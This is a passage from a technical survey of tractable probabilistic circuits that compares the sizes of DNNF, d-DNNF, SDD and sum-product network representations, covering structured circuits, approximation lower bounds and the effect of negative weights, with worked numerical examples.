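Some functions have small circuits in group B but need exponentially large ones in group C, and for others the reverse holds. The proof of one direction again uses hidden variables. It starts with a formula made of clauses such as "*x* or *y*", without negations, and replaces each clause with "(not *z* and *x*) or (*z* and *y*)", using a new variable *z* for each clause. The new formula is deterministic, because the two children of each OR require opposite values of *z*, and weakly decomposable, because the original variables never appear negated. If it had a small DNNF, forgetting the new variables would give a small DNNF for the original formula, but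 some formulas of this kind have none.

In the other direction, de Colnet and Mengel restrict the Sauerhoff function to matrices with exactly *k* 1s. For at least one *k*, the restricted function still has no small d-DNNF, since otherwise an OR over all values of *k* would give a small d-DNNF for the whole function. It does have a small DNNF, because a circuit can count the 1s. But it has no small circuit that is deterministic and weakly decomposable. In such a circuit, each certificate would have to include every bit, because changing an omitted bit would leave the certificate true but change the number of 1s. De Colnet and Mengel prove that circuits with this property are easy to make smooth and that the smooth circuits convert into d-DNNFs of polynomial size, so a small one would give the small d-DNNF already ruled out.

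The repair from the first section, which multiplies a child that lacks a variable *x* by "*x* or not *x*", makes any decomposable circuit smooth with a modest increase in size. Each connection needs at most one repair per variable, so a circuit with 10,000 nodes over 100 variables grows to a few million nodes at most.

The repair can fail in a weakly decomposable circuit. In (*x* + *y*)(*x* + *z*), the child *y* lacks *x*. Multiplying *y* by "*x* or not *x*" puts "not *x*" on one side of the product and *x* on the other, so the circuit is no longer weakly decomposable. No other method can always keep the circuit small. If one could, every formula made of clauses without negations would have a small smooth circuit, since such formulas are already weakly decomposable. They would then all have small DNNFs by the conversion within group B, but some do not.

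We also can't leave the circuit as it is if we want marginals. The values of (*x* + *y*)(*x* + *z*) over all eight assignments to *x*, *y* and *z* add up to 10, but a pass with every input set to 1 returns 4. The circuits in group A can be exponentially smaller than sum-product networks, but they lose this advantage once we make them smooth so that a single pass gives correct marginals.

Negative constants also give no advantage in a deterministic circuit that never outputs a negative number. Only one certificate contributes to the value of each assignment, so its negative constants must cancel in pairs. De Colnet and Mengel conclude that we can make every negative constant in such a circuit positive without changing its output or size. The 2^Ω(*n*) bound for the coin-toss distribution therefore also holds for deterministic circuits with negative constants.

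## What is lost when every part must split the variables the same way?

In the classes from the previous section, each product node can split its variables differently. In a structured-decomposable circuit, every split must follow a single variable tree chosen in advance. This restriction lets us multiply two circuits in polynomial time if they follow the same tree. But some functions with small deterministic decomposable circuits have only exponentially large structured-decomposable circuits.

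### What a shared tree makes possible

Suppose we learn that the road is wet or the bus is late, and want to update the bus network from the first section. We can write this condition as a small circuit, "wet, or dry and late". The network's tree separates rain from the other two variables and then road from bus, and the condition's circuit follows the same tree once we add an input for rain that always equals 1. Multiplying the two circuits gives a network that keeps the value of every assignment that meets the condition and outputs 0 for the rest. With nothing observed, the new network's root has the value 0.612, the probability of the condition. Given the condition, the probability of rain rises from 0.48 to about 0.56.

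To multiply two sum nodes, we multiply out the brackets, so (F₁ + F₂)(G₁ + G₂) becomes a sum of four smaller products. To multiply two product nodes, we regroup their factors. If F = F₁(rain) × F₂(road, bus) and G = G₁(rain) × G₂(road, bus), then FG = (F₁G₁) × (F₂G₂), and the two new factors share no variables. We repeat this down to the inputs. We need to multiply each pair of nodes only once, so the size of the result is at most proportional to the product of the two sizes. *Proof Systems Based on Structured Circuits* (Berkholz and Micun, 2026) states this bound for structured d-DNNFs.

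The regrouping fails if G is instead G₁(rain, road) × G₂(bus). The road now occurs in both F₂ and G₁, so we cannot sort the four factors into two groups that share no variable. Peharz points out that a product of one-variable inputs, or a mixture of such products, can still be combined with any decomposable and smooth circuit, because we can split each product in any way we like.

Every AND gate has to follow the tree, including the two in a decision "(*x* and *A*) or (not *x* and *B*)", which diagrams usually draw as a single node. *On complexity of restricted fragments of Decision DNNF* (2025) notes that if only the drawn AND gates follow the tree, we can no longer combine two circuits on the same tree efficiently.

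Zhang and colleagues list other uses of multiplication, such as computing a classifier's average prediction and controlling the text that a language model generates. Squaring a circuit multiplies it by itself, which guarantees a non-negative output even if some weights are negative. The published circuits of this kind followed a single tree until *A Quantum Information Theoretic Approach to Tractable Probabilistic Models* (2025) showed how to build decomposable ones that don't follow a single tree.

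### Two patterns and three trees

A function can be easy under one split and hard under another. In the *adjacent pattern* over 20 bits, bit 1 equals bit 2, bit 3 equals bit 4, and so on. In the *distant pattern*, bit 1 equals bit 11, bit 2 equals bit 12, and so on. A split that separates the two bits of *k* pairs needs 2ᵏ products, by the rank argument from the second section.

| First split in the tree | Products for the adjacent pattern | Products for the distant pattern |
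|---|---|---|
| Bits 1–10 and bits 11–20 | 1 | 1,024 |
| Odd bits and even bits | 1,024 | 1 |
| Bits 1–4 with 11–14, and the other twelve | 1 | 1 |

The first two trees, which are the most obvious, each suit only one pattern. The third suits both if it then divides the bits into blocks such as {1, 2, 11, 12}. Every pair in either pattern then lies inside a block, and no split within a block needs more than four products. A mixture of the two patterns therefore has a small structured circuit.

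Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Expressivity Boundary of Probabilistic Circuits*, trained circuits on similar patterns to compare them with Transformers, and each circuit did well only on the pattern that suited its tree. They also prove that if *A* and *B* each have a small structured circuit, but no single tree gives small circuits for both, then the mixture "*s* and *A*, or not *s* and *B*", where *s* is a new variable, has a small decomposable circuit but no small structured one. The decomposable circuit joins the circuits for *A* and *B* with two products and a sum. A structured circuit for the mixture cannot be small, because fixing *s* would leave circuits for *A* and for *B* that are no larger and follow the same tree.

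### A pair that no tree suits

The theorem assumes that such a pair exists but does not construct one. The row test and column test from the previous section are one such pair. Each has a small structured circuit, but one reads the *n* × *n* matrix row by row and the other column by column.

Every variable tree has a branch that holds between a third and two thirds of the bits. If we give those bits to Alice and the rest to Bob, most rows or most columns are mixed, as in the previous section. If most rows are mixed, every rectangle with this partition contains almost equal numbers of matrices that pass and fail the row test. A structured circuit with *s* nodes for the row test gives at most *s* rectangles, all with this partition and containing only matrices that pass. Each rectangle therefore holds only an exponentially small share of the matrices, so *s* is at least 2^Ω(*n*). If most columns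 are mixed, the same argument applies to the column test.

If a coin chooses the test and we record the coin as a variable, the function has a deterministic decomposable circuit with about 36*n*² gates, but every structured one needs 2^Ω(*n*). Removing the coin does not make the structured circuits small. The small DNNF for "passes at least one test" uses some rectangles that split most rows and others that split most columns. A structured circuit follows a single tree, so all its rectangles have the same partition. If that partition splits most rows, the rectangles cover almost none of the matrices that pass only the row test.

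Beame and Liew found simpler functions of this kind, each an OR of two-variable ANDs. These functions have polynomial-size *free decision diagrams*, which test one variable at a time and may use a different order on each path. But they need exponentially large *sentential decision diagrams*, a kind of structured d-DNNF. Beame and Liew show that if a sentential decision diagram has size *S*, Alice and Bob can compute its function by exchanging about (log₂ *S*)² bits, for some nearly balanced partition taken from the tree. A function that needs 400 bits under every such partition therefore needs a diagram with about 2²⁰ nodes, or a million.

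### Separations among structured circuits

Structured circuits also differ in size from one another. In the table, a *quasi-polynomial* gap means that size *s* grows to about *s*^(log *s*).

| Narrower class | Wider class | Largest proven gap | Function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered decision diagrams | Tree decision diagrams | Quasi-polynomial, and no larger | Formulas whose variables interact in a tree-like way |
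| Ordered decision diagrams | Sentential decision diagrams | Exponential | Hidden weighted bit |
| Sentential decision diagrams | Structured d-DNNFs | Quasi-polynomial, perhaps larger | OR of non-overlapping ANDs, with rearranged variables |
| Structured d-DNNFs | d-DNNFs | Exponential | Row or column test, with the coin recorded |

An ordered decision diagram tests one variable at a time in a fixed order, while a *sentential decision diagram* (SDD) can branch on several at once. At each branching of the tree, an SDD lists non-overlapping cases that together cover every possibility for the variables on the left, and it pairs each case with a condition on the variables on the right.

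Simone Bova proved in 2016 that SDDs can be exponentially smaller than ordered diagrams. Earlier work had found only a quasi-polynomial gap. The *hidden weighted bit* function, which counts the 1s in a string and returns the bit at that position, shows how this can happen. For 01101 the count is 3, so the function returns the third bit, which is 1.

Suppose an ordered diagram reads 200 bits from left to right and must output the bit whose position equals the number of 1s. After 100 bits, 50 of which are 1s, the final count could still be any number from 50 to 150. The diagram must therefore store all the bits at positions 50 to 100, which takes about 2.3 × 10¹⁵ nodes. Randal Bryant proved in 1991 that diagrams using any other order also need exponentially many nodes.

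An SDD can put the first 199 bits on the left and the last bit on the right. Each case on the left fixes the count *w* so far and the values of bits *w* and *w* + 1. If the last bit is 0, the answer is bit *w*, and if it is 1, the answer is bit *w* + 1. There are at most 800 cases, and an ordered diagram with fewer than 20,000 decisions can check each one, so the whole SDD has fewer than 16 million decisions. It is smaller than a single ordered diagram for the whole function because it checks each case separately, while the single diagram has to track all the cases at once.

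*A canonical generalization of OBDD* (2026), by Florent Capelli and colleagues, introduced *tree decision diagrams*, which follow a variable tree but are more restricted than SDDs. At each branching, every assignment to the variables below makes exactly one node true, once we add a node for "none of the others". Berkholz and Micun (2026) prove in *Restructuring Tree Decision Diagrams* that these diagrams are at most quasi-polynomially smaller than ordered ones. They build an ordered diagram for each side of a branching, put the larger one on top, and attach a copy of the smaller one to each of its outputs. There are at most *w* outputs, where the *width* *w* is the largest number of nodes at any branching. Each variable is on the copied side at most log₂ *n* times, because only the smaller side is copied. For 64 variables and *w* = 10, the ordered diagram has at most about 64 × 10⁶ decision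 nodes.

### Negation

SDDs are easy to negate. At each OR gate, the conditions on the left cover every case, so we keep them and negate the conditions on the right. In a structured d-DNNF, the children of an OR gate cannot be true together, but they need not cover every case. Bollig and Farenholtz (2019), in *On the relation between structured d-DNNFs and SDDs*, prove that a function has a small SDD if both the function and its negation have small structured d-DNNFs on the same tree. Therefore, if a function has a small structured d-DNNF but no small SDD, its negation has no small structured d-DNNF on the same tree.

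Vinall-Smeeth found such functions, settling a question open since 2008. The proof starts with a function from communication complexity, an OR of about 2ᵏ ANDs, each with at most *k* literals (variables or negated variables). No assignment satisfies two of the ANDs, so the OR is deterministic. Each AND can follow any variable tree, so the function has a structured d-DNNF with about 2ᵏ gates on every tree. But for one partition of the variables, covering the assignments that make the function false takes about 2^(*k*²) rectangles.

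This does not give a lower bound by itself, because a circuit could use a tree that avoids the hard partition. Vinall-Smeeth replaces each variable by the OR of several copies and adds inputs that select a rearrangement of the copies. Some setting of the new inputs then recreates the hard partition, whichever balanced partition the tree contains. The new formula is still an OR of non-overlapping ANDs, so it has a structured d-DNNF of modest size *s*. Every structured DNNF for its negation, deterministic or not, needs about *s*^(log *s*) gates, ignoring smaller factors in the exponent. If *s* is a million, this is about 10¹²⁰. An SDD for the new formula must be about as large, because SDDs are easy to negate.

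A *probabilistic sentential decision diagram* (PSDD) is an SDD with weights that represent a probability distribution. Vinall-Smeeth extends the result to PSDDs through their supports. Some functions have a deterministic structured circuit of size *s*, but every PSDD for them has size about *s*^(log *s*). Choosing PSDDs may therefore lead to larger models, and the extra size is not needed for multiplication, which every structured circuit already allows.

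Mixing models can also require a much larger circuit. Vinall-Smeeth gives two functions with deterministic structured circuits of size *s* on the same tree whose sum needs about *s*^(log *s*) nodes if the circuit must stay deterministic and structured. If the circuit need not be deterministic, one extra sum node is enough.

### Rebuilding a circuit for another tree

To multiply two circuits that follow different trees, we could first rebuild one to match the other. Zhang and colleagues start by turning the circuit being rebuilt into a Bayesian network with a hidden variable for each branching of its old tree. Each hidden variable records which product node the calculation uses at that branching, so it has at most *h* values, where *h* is the largest number of product nodes with the same scope. The original circuit has size O(*nh*²) for *n* variables.

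For each branching of the new tree, Zhang and colleagues look for a small set of hidden variables that, once known, make the variables below the branching independent of all the others. The new circuit has a node for each combination of values of these hidden variables. Its size is O(*nh*ᵏ), where *k* is the largest number of hidden variables involved at any branching and its two children. If the original circuit is deterministic, so is the new one, but they leave open whether the method gives the smallest possible circuit.

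In a chain, a run of consecutive variables depends on the rest only through the hidden states at its two ends. So if the new tree always groups consecutive variables, *k* is 3. With 1,000 variables and *h* = 100, the size grows from 10⁷ to 10⁹, up to constant factors. In the worst case, *k* grows in proportion to *n*, so the size is exponential in *n*.

No method for rebuilding a circuit to fit a different tree can always avoid exponential growth. The adjacent pattern over 20 bits has a deterministic structured circuit with fewer than 100 nodes, but any circuit that first separates odd from even bits needs 1,024 products, or 2^(*n*/2) for *n* bits. Zhao and colleagues prove that, if #P problems have no fast algorithms, no polynomial-time algorithm can rebuild every deterministic structured circuit for every tree. The adjacent pattern gives the same conclusion without that assumption, because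 the output would be too large to write down in polynomial time.

If we only want a shallower circuit and may choose the new tree, the size need only grow polynomially. Zhang and colleagues show that every structured circuit has a structured equivalent of depth O(log *n*) and size O(*nh*³). In the example above, this size bound is about 10⁹, while the general depth reduction from the third section gives about 10²¹ and may produce a circuit that is not structured.

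Some circuits that follow no tree can also be multiplied. In a *contiguous* circuit, the scope of every node is a run of consecutive variables. For example, ½ *p*(*x*₁) *p*(*x*₂, *x*₃) + ½ *p*(*x*₁, *x*₂) *p*(*x*₃) is contiguous but not structured. If *A* is contiguous and follows a chain-shaped tree, its product with any contiguous circuit *B* has size O(|*A*|²|*B*|). This covers the product of a hidden Markov model, which is a chain, and a probabilistic grammar for sentences of a fixed length. If *A* instead follows a tree of depth *d*, the bound is O(|*A*|^(12*d*)|*B*|). A balanced tree over 1,000 variables has depth 10, so the exponent is 120, which is too large for the bound to guarantee a usable algorithm.

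Berkholz and Micun give an algorithm that converts a tree decision diagram to a new tree in time polynomial in the combined size of the old and new diagrams, so if a small diagram exists for the new tree, the algorithm finds it quickly. It works up the new tree from the variables, combining the nodes on the two sides of each branching in all possible ways. It keeps one sample assignment for each combination, and merges two combinations if fixing either sample in the original diagram leaves the same function. The original can also be an SDD or a structured d-DNNF, but the result must be a tree decision diagram. Whether a similar algorithm can produce SDDs or structured d-DNNFs is open.

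A related gap affects automated proofs. A program can prove that a formula has no solution by building a circuit for each clause and combining the circuits step by step until the result is always false. Another program must be able to check each step quickly. Berkholz and Micun show that such proofs can be much shorter with SDDs or structured d-DNNFs than with ordered diagrams, if the only step allowed besides combining circuits is changing the order or tree. Nobody knows a polynomial-time way to check that two SDDs on different trees represent the same function, so the proofs in their system may change the tree only by small local steps.

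## Do circuits shrink if small errors are allowed?

A network learned from a sample can at best approximate the true distribution, so lower bounds for exact circuits matter less when a small circuit comes close enough. Chattopadhyay and colleagues' distribution, which gives slightly more weight to spanning trees, can be represented exactly only by an exponentially large network, but a network with a single product node approximates it extremely closely. For some other distributions, even a very rough approximation needs exponentially many nodes.

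### Two measures of error

The *total variation distance* between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. It equals half the sum of the absolute differences in probability over all assignments. The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* from *P* to *Q* is the average of ln(*P*/*Q*) over assignments drawn from *P*.

As an example, let *P* be the distribution of rain and wet roads in the deterministic bus network from the first section. Let *Q* have the same overall probabilities of rain and of a wet road, but make the two independent.

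| Outcome | *P* | *Q* | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain, wet road | 0.30 | 0.18 | +0.12 |
| Rain, dry road | 0.10 | 0.22 | −0.12 |
| No rain, wet road | 0.15 | 0.27 | −0.12 |
| No rain, dry road | 0.45 | 0.33 | +0.12 |

The absolute differences add up to 0.48, so the total variation distance is 0.24. The two distributions differ by this much on the event "rain and a wet road, or no rain and a dry road", which has probability 0.75 under *P* and 0.51 under *Q*. The KL divergence is about 0.126. *Pinsker's inequality* bounds the total variation distance by the square root of half the KL divergence, which is 0.251 here.

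Learning algorithms usually minimise KL divergence, because this makes the observed data as probable as possible. Bounds on total variation limit these algorithms too. If every small network is at least 0.1 away from a distribution in total variation, its KL divergence from that distribution is at least 0.02.

*Computational Explorations of Total Variation Distance* (2025) cites a proof by Bhattacharyya and colleagues that exactly computing the total variation distance between two distributions is #P-complete, even if all variables are independent in both distributions.

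### Shallow circuits

A network with a single layer of products needs 1,024 products to represent exactly the uniform distribution over 20-bit strings whose two halves match, while a network with two such layers can do it with 71 nodes in total. Answering a question from Delalleau and Bengio, Martens and Medabalimi proved that a large gap remains even if the shallow network gives up to a quarter of its probability to strings whose halves differ and the probabilities of the matching strings vary by up to a factor of two. For *n*-bit strings, the shallow network still needs at least 2^(*n*/2)/12 products, which is 86 for 20 bits and 9.4 × 10¹³ for 100 bits.

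Small changes to an identity matrix cannot reduce its rank by much. We write the probabilities as a matrix, with a row for each first half and a column for each second half, and multiply every entry by 1,024. The exact distribution gives the identity matrix. For a network at total variation distance ε from the exact distribution, the absolute changes to the entries add up to 2ε × 1,024. If these changes add up to less than 1 in a row, its diagonal entry is still larger than the sum of all its other entries. Rows that meet this condition are linearly independent, and at most 2ε × 1,024 rows can fail it.

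An error of ε = 0.1 therefore leaves a rank of at least 820, so the network needs at least 820 products. Martens and Medabalimi's own lemma gives a bound half as large. Leaving out 102 of the 1,024 strings gives a network with 922 products and an error just under 0.1, so allowing this error reduces the number of products needed by between 10% and 20%. The same calculation applies to a structured circuit whose variable tree separates the two halves at the top.

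A weaker measure of error seems to give the opposite answer. Jaini, Poupart and Yu, in *Deep Homogeneous Mixture Models* (2018), proved that a mixture of O(1/ε²) products can approximate any sum-product network with error ε, regardless of the network's depth or number of variables. But ε here is the largest error in any single coefficient (the *ℓ∞ norm*) when we expand the network into one flat mixture. For yes/no variables with indicators as inputs, these coefficients are the probabilities of the individual assignments.

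A list of random samples gives a similar guarantee. We draw 10,000 strings from the distribution over 100-bit strings with matching halves and give each a product with weight 1/10,000. Every string's probability is then almost certainly correct to within 0.0001, because the 2⁵⁰ matching strings all have true probabilities close to zero. But the samples cover only about one matching string in 10¹¹, so the total variation distance is almost 1, the largest possible value.

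To guarantee a total variation distance of 0.1 for 20 variables, the error on each of the 2²⁰ assignments must be below about 1.9 × 10⁻⁷. The bound then allows roughly 2.7 × 10¹³ products, while a full lookup table has about a million. Jaini and colleagues call the resulting bound on total variation "disappointing". They also note that their construction requires knowing the distribution's coefficients, which a learner does not have.

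A second, more practical result bounds the KL divergence of a mixture learned from data by adding one component at a time. After *t* components, the divergence is at most a constant divided by *t*. The constant grows with the number of components of the chosen kind that an exact representation would need. For shallow components and a typical deep distribution, that number is exponential in the number of variables. In experiments fitting 20,000 samples from 16-dimensional distributions, deeper components sharply reduced the number of steps. They also reduced the total running time, although each step took longer.

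### Approximating a logical function

For logical circuits, the simplest measure of error is the share of all assignments on which the circuit gives the wrong answer. By this measure, many functions are easy to approximate because they are rarely true. For example, the 20-bit equality function is true on only 1,024 of its 1,048,576 assignments, so a circuit that always outputs "false" is wrong on less than 0.1% of them. In *Lower Bounds for Approximate Knowledge Compilation*, de Colnet and Mengel call this *weak approximation* and propose *strong approximation*, which compares the number of errors with the number of satisfying assignments. A strong approximation of the equality function with error 10% may make at most 102 mistakes, which rules out the always-false circuit. A d-DNNF that meets this standard can also be used to count the function's satisfying assignments to within 10%.

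Allowing errors sometimes makes circuits much smaller, even by the stricter standard. A *knapsack function* is true when a chosen set of items fits within a weight limit. Some knapsack functions need exponentially large ordered decision diagrams, because the diagram must track the weight so far, which can take exponentially many values. De Colnet and Mengel point out that work by Gopalan and colleagues in 2011 gives strong approximations whose size is polynomial in the number of items and 1/ε. Intuitively, two weights can share a node if they leave almost the same number of ways to choose the remaining items. Chubarian and Turán extended this in 2020 to certain classifiers based on Bayesian networks.

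But de Colnet and Mengel show that, for every error below one half, some functions of *n* variables need a d-DNNF of size 2^Ω(*n*) for even a weak approximation. An error of one half is trivial, since either "true" or "false" is correct on at least half of the inputs.

Their proof uses discrepancy. In the hard functions, every balanced rectangle contains almost equal numbers of true and false assignments. The assignments on which a d-DNNF with *s* gates outputs "true" can be split into at most *s* disjoint balanced rectangles. Always outputting "false" is correct on about half of all assignments, and changing the output to "true" on a rectangle adds almost as many errors as it corrects. If the net gain per rectangle is at most 2⁻³⁰ of all assignments, reducing the error from 50% to 10% takes at least 0.4 × 2³⁰ rectangles, or about 430 million. De Colnet and Mengel use a similar argument for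 strong approximation, with functions that have few satisfying assignments. These functions test whether a string belongs to a *linear code*, a set of strings that pass a fixed list of parity checks.

### Sum-product networks of any shape

Functions with such small discrepancy are also hard for sum-product networks, whether or not the networks are deterministic. Suppose the target is the uniform distribution over the satisfying assignments of such a function. By Martens and Medabalimi's decomposition, a network with *s* nodes is a sum of at most *s*² products *g* × *h* over balanced partitions. Ignoring negligible values, we can cut each product into polynomially many pieces on which *g* and *h* hardly vary. Each piece is a balanced rectangle with almost constant weight, so it gives nearly as much probability to non-satisfying assignments as to satisfying ones. The only exceptions are very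 small pieces, to which the target gives almost no probability.

A small network can therefore match at most about as much of the target's probability as it places on false assignments. If it places a share *w* of its own probability there, it misses at least about 1 − *w* of the target's. The total variation distance is at least the larger of these two shares, so it is at least about one half. A network with a single product node that makes all assignments equally likely already has a distance of about one half, but reducing the distance to 0.49 takes exponentially many nodes.

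The marginals of such a distribution can still be easy to compute. For example, a host might choose at random among all guest lists that contain an even number of pairs of friends. If the friendships form a suitable expander, every balanced split of the guests separates many pairs of friends, so the discrepancy is exponentially small. Finding a marginal means counting the solutions of one quadratic equation whose variables are bits, which takes polynomial time. Every small network has an error of nearly one half for this distribution, while Martens and Medabalimi's spanning-tree theorem gives no minimum error.

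### Finding a close model

A model that closely approximates a distribution may also be hard to find. *On the Hardness of Approximating Distributions with Tractable Probabilistic Models* (Leland and Choi, NeurIPS 2025) proves this for every type of model that can compute marginals quickly, including sum-product networks and models that use negative weights or determinants.

They show that a fast method for building close models would also solve the satisfiability problem, which asks whether a logical formula has any solution. Given a formula *F* over *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, they add a variable *y* and form a new formula:

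(*y* AND *F*) OR (¬*y* AND *x*₁ AND … AND *x*ₙ)

The new formula has all the solutions of *F*, with *y* true, and one extra solution with *y* false. The target is the uniform distribution over these solutions. If *F* has no solution, *y* is true with probability 0. One solution is enough to raise this probability to 1/2, and seven solutions raise it to 7/8.

Suppose a method builds a model within total variation distance 1/4 of the target. The model's probability for *y* is then below 1/4 if *F* has no solution and above 1/4 if it has one. Computing this marginal is therefore enough to tell whether *F* has a solution, so building the model is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as satisfiability. By Pinsker's inequality, building a model with KL divergence below 1/8 is also NP-hard.

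This does not show that a close model has to be large. If *F* has exactly one solution, the target gives probability 1/2 to each of two assignments. A network with one sum, two products and at most 2*n* + 2 inputs represents this target exactly. For 100 variables, that is at most 205 nodes. Building the network is hard only because it requires finding the solution. Leland and Choi infer that polynomial-size models cannot come close to every distribution unless P = NP. The reduction alone does not establish this, although the guest-list distribution shows it for sum-product networks without any assumption.

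### Deterministic circuits

Leland and Choi also state a size bound for approximating the coin-toss distribution from "What does determinism cost?", which is over *n* × *n* matrices that pass the row test or the column test. This distribution has a non-deterministic network of size O(*n*²). By their theorem, every deterministic and decomposable circuit that approximates it to within a total variation distance of slightly less than 1/16 has 2^Ω(*n*) nodes.

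The proof first replaces the target with the uniform distribution over all matrices that pass at least one test. It then converts the deterministic circuit into a d-DNNF by removing every assignment whose probability is below a threshold. Finally, it uses Sauerhoff's result that a d-DNNF for "passes at least one test" needs 2^Ω(*n*) gates if its error is noticeably below 1/4. This last step is sound, and 1/4 is the best possible limit, since always answering "true" is wrong for only a quarter of all matrices. The other two steps, which also appear in Leland and Choi's first preprint, do not work as written.

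The first step wrongly treats the two distributions as almost identical. Matrices that pass both tests have total probability 1/2 under the target distribution but only 1/3 under the uniform one, so the distance between the two distributions is about 1/6, well above the 1/16 that the theorem allows. Leland and Choi's bound compares the probabilities of a single matrix and does not add up the differences over all matrices.

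The second step removes unlikely assignments by deleting edges, but likely and unlikely assignments can use the same edges. Consider 20 independent coins that each land heads with probability 0.9. A deterministic network with 61 nodes represents them. Every sequence with six or more tails has a probability below 2⁻²¹, the threshold for 20 variables. But every edge is used by some sequence with at most one tail, whose probability is at least 0.0135, so deleting any edge would remove a likely sequence. A circuit that excluded exactly the unlikely sequences would have to count the tails. If the coins had different biases, it would have to compute a knapsack function, and some such functions require exponentially large ordered decision diagrams.

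The theorem is still true, and a different argument proves it. As in the exact case, a small deterministic circuit divides the matrices it gives positive probability into a few disjoint rectangles, each with many mixed rows or many mixed columns. By Sauerhoff's balance property, the rectangles with many mixed rows contain about as many matrices that pass only the column test as matrices that pass both, and the rectangles with many mixed columns contain about as many that pass only the row test as pass both. The rectangles are disjoint and only a quarter of all matrices pass both tests, so these two groups of matrices that pass only one test together make up at most about a quarter of all matrices.

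Half of all matrices pass exactly one test, so about another quarter remain, and the target gives these remaining matrices probability 1/4. The circuit either gives them probability zero or puts them in the other kind of rectangle, where matrices that fail both tests are about equally common. Cutting the rectangles into pieces of almost constant weight, as before, shows that the circuit can match the target on the remaining matrices only by giving as much probability to matrices that fail both tests. If it gives probability *w* to matrices that fail both tests, it misses at least about 1/4 − *w* of the target. The larger of *w* and 1/4 − *w* is at least 1/8. Therefore, every deterministic circuit whose error is below 1/8 by any fixed margin has 2^Ω(*n*) nodes, which improves on the theorem's limit of 1/16.

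### Rare events

If a circuit's total variation distance from the target is below 0.01, every marginal it computes is correct to within 0.01, as Leland and Choi note. This bound is little help for events much rarer than 1 in 100. Suppose one patient in 10,000 has a disease, and a model underestimates that probability by a factor of 1,000. The total variation distance is still only about 0.0001, and the KL divergence about 0.0006.

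Conditional probabilities can be just as wrong. Suppose 90% of patients with the disease need surgery. A model that gives these patients a 10% chance of needing it, but is otherwise exact, has a total variation distance of only 0.00008 from the true distribution.

A stricter standard would require every marginal to be correct to within a fixed percentage. Leland and Choi prove that if a model's marginals are all within a factor of 1 + ε of the true values, its total variation distance is at most ε/2. This standard is hard to meet in general. Dagum and Luby showed in 1993 that approximating the marginals of a Bayesian network to within a fixed factor is NP-hard.

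The guarantee is also of little use for estimating the probability of the most probable assignment. A deterministic circuit within 0.01 of the target gives that probability to within 0.01. But in a model with 100 variables, every assignment may have a probability far below 0.01, so an answer of zero would also meet the guarantee.

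## Do negative weights remove the bounds?

Negative weights remove some of the exponential lower bounds but not others. Suppose a host gives each guest list the weight (*p* − 1)², where *p* is the number of pairs of friends on the list. If the friendships form a suitable expander, every sum-product network for this distribution is exponentially large. But a decomposable circuit that may use negative weights can compute it with 45,151 products for 100 people and 300 friendships. Bounds that rely on the rank of a matrix, or on determinism, still hold.

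### Where the proofs use the sign

The proofs first write a small circuit's output as a sum of a few products *g* × *h* over balanced partitions, a step de Colnet and Mengel also state for circuits with negative constants. Only the next step, that each product's support lies within the output's support, requires the products to be non-negative. *Strongly Exponential Separation Between Monotone VP and Monotone VNP* (2019) explains that if a set of monomials is hard enough to cover, every polynomial with positive coefficients on exactly those monomials needs a large monotone circuit.

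Suppose the guests consist of *k* couples, the two members of each couple are friends, and there are no other friendships. A partition puts one member of each couple on the left and the other on the right. Then

(*p* − 1)² = 1 − *p* + 2*q*,

where *q* is the number of ways to pick two of the *p* complete couples on the list. Both *p* and *q* are sums of products across the partition, so the whole expression takes 1 + *k* + *k*(*k* − 1)/2 products. On a list with exactly one complete couple, the first term is 1, the second is −1 and the total is 0. The first term is positive outside the support, which non-negative terms never are.

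Without negative terms, every product must be zero on lists with exactly one complete couple. There are 3ᵏ lists with no complete couple, because each couple can send nobody, only its left member or only its right member. With the other couples' choices fixed, a product cannot be nonzero for all three of a couple's options, since it would then also be nonzero when both members come. By induction over the couples, each product is nonzero on at most 2ᵏ of the 3ᵏ lists, so the sum needs at least (3/2)ᵏ products.

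| Couples (*k*) | Products that suffice with negative terms | Products needed without them |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 211 | 3,326 |
| 40 | 821 | 11 million |
| 100 | 5,051 | 4 × 10¹⁷ |

### One subtraction is enough

Leslie Valiant, a computer scientist, proved in 1980 that some polynomials with non-negative coefficients have polynomial-size circuits but need monotone circuits of size 2^Ω(√*n*). He also showed that a circuit never needs more than one subtraction. To see why, we can store the value of each node as a difference *P* − *N* of two non-negative numbers. To add two nodes, we add their *P* parts and their *N* parts separately. To multiply them, we use

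(*P*₁ − *N*₁)(*P*₂ − *N*₂) = (*P*₁*P*₂ + *N*₁*N*₂) − (*P*₁*N*₂ + *N*₁*P*₂).

Everything inside the brackets is monotone, so the only subtraction happens at the root. The circuit grows by a constant factor.

Later examples either had weaker lower bounds or needed a deep circuit even with subtraction. In December 2025, Cavalar and colleagues removed both drawbacks with the guest-list polynomial. A depth-three circuit with subtraction computes it in size O(*n*³), while monotone circuits of any depth need size 2^Ω(*n*). For 100 people and 300 friendships, the small circuit subtracts a sum of 300 products from a sum of 44,851 products. Each product has one factor per person. If the person belongs to a friendship that the product counts, the factor is the indicator that they are invited. Otherwise, it is the sum of the indicators for being invited and not being invited.

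This circuit is decomposable and smooth, so one pass still computes any marginal, whatever the signs of the weights. De Colnet and Mengel asked in 2021 which classes of decomposable circuits can be made substantially smaller by allowing negative constants. The guest lists show that smooth decomposable circuits can become exponentially smaller.

### Determinants

The spanning-tree distribution, which needs an exponentially large sum-product network, also becomes easy with subtraction. For three towns A, B and C, let *x*, *y* and *z* stand for the roads AB, AC and BC. The matrix-tree theorem gives the determinant

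(*x* + *y*)(*x* + *z*) − *x*² = *xy* + *xz* + *yz*,

which has one term for each of the three spanning trees. Multiplying out the brackets also produces *x*², a "tree" that uses the road AB twice, and the subtraction removes it.

The variable *x* occurs in both brackets, so this circuit is not decomposable. Only its output is multilinear. Broadrick and colleagues note that nobody knows whether polynomial-size circuits can compute determinants if every node has to be multilinear. It is therefore unclear whether negative weights alone would allow a small decomposable circuit for spanning trees.

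Random spanning trees are an example of a *determinantal point process*, a distribution over subsets in which the probability of a subset comes from a determinant. In the usual form, a symmetric matrix *L* records how similar the items are, and the weight of a subset is the determinant of the submatrix of *L* with that subset's rows and columns. For two photographs with similarity 0.8, *L* has 1s on the diagonal and 0.8 elsewhere. The empty set and each single photograph have weight 1, and the pair has weight 1 − 0.64 = 0.36. The total is 3.36, so the process picks both photographs with probability 0.11. If their similarity were 0, the probability would be 0.25. For any number of items, the total is the determinant of *L* plus the identity matrix, so we can compute it without listing the subsets.

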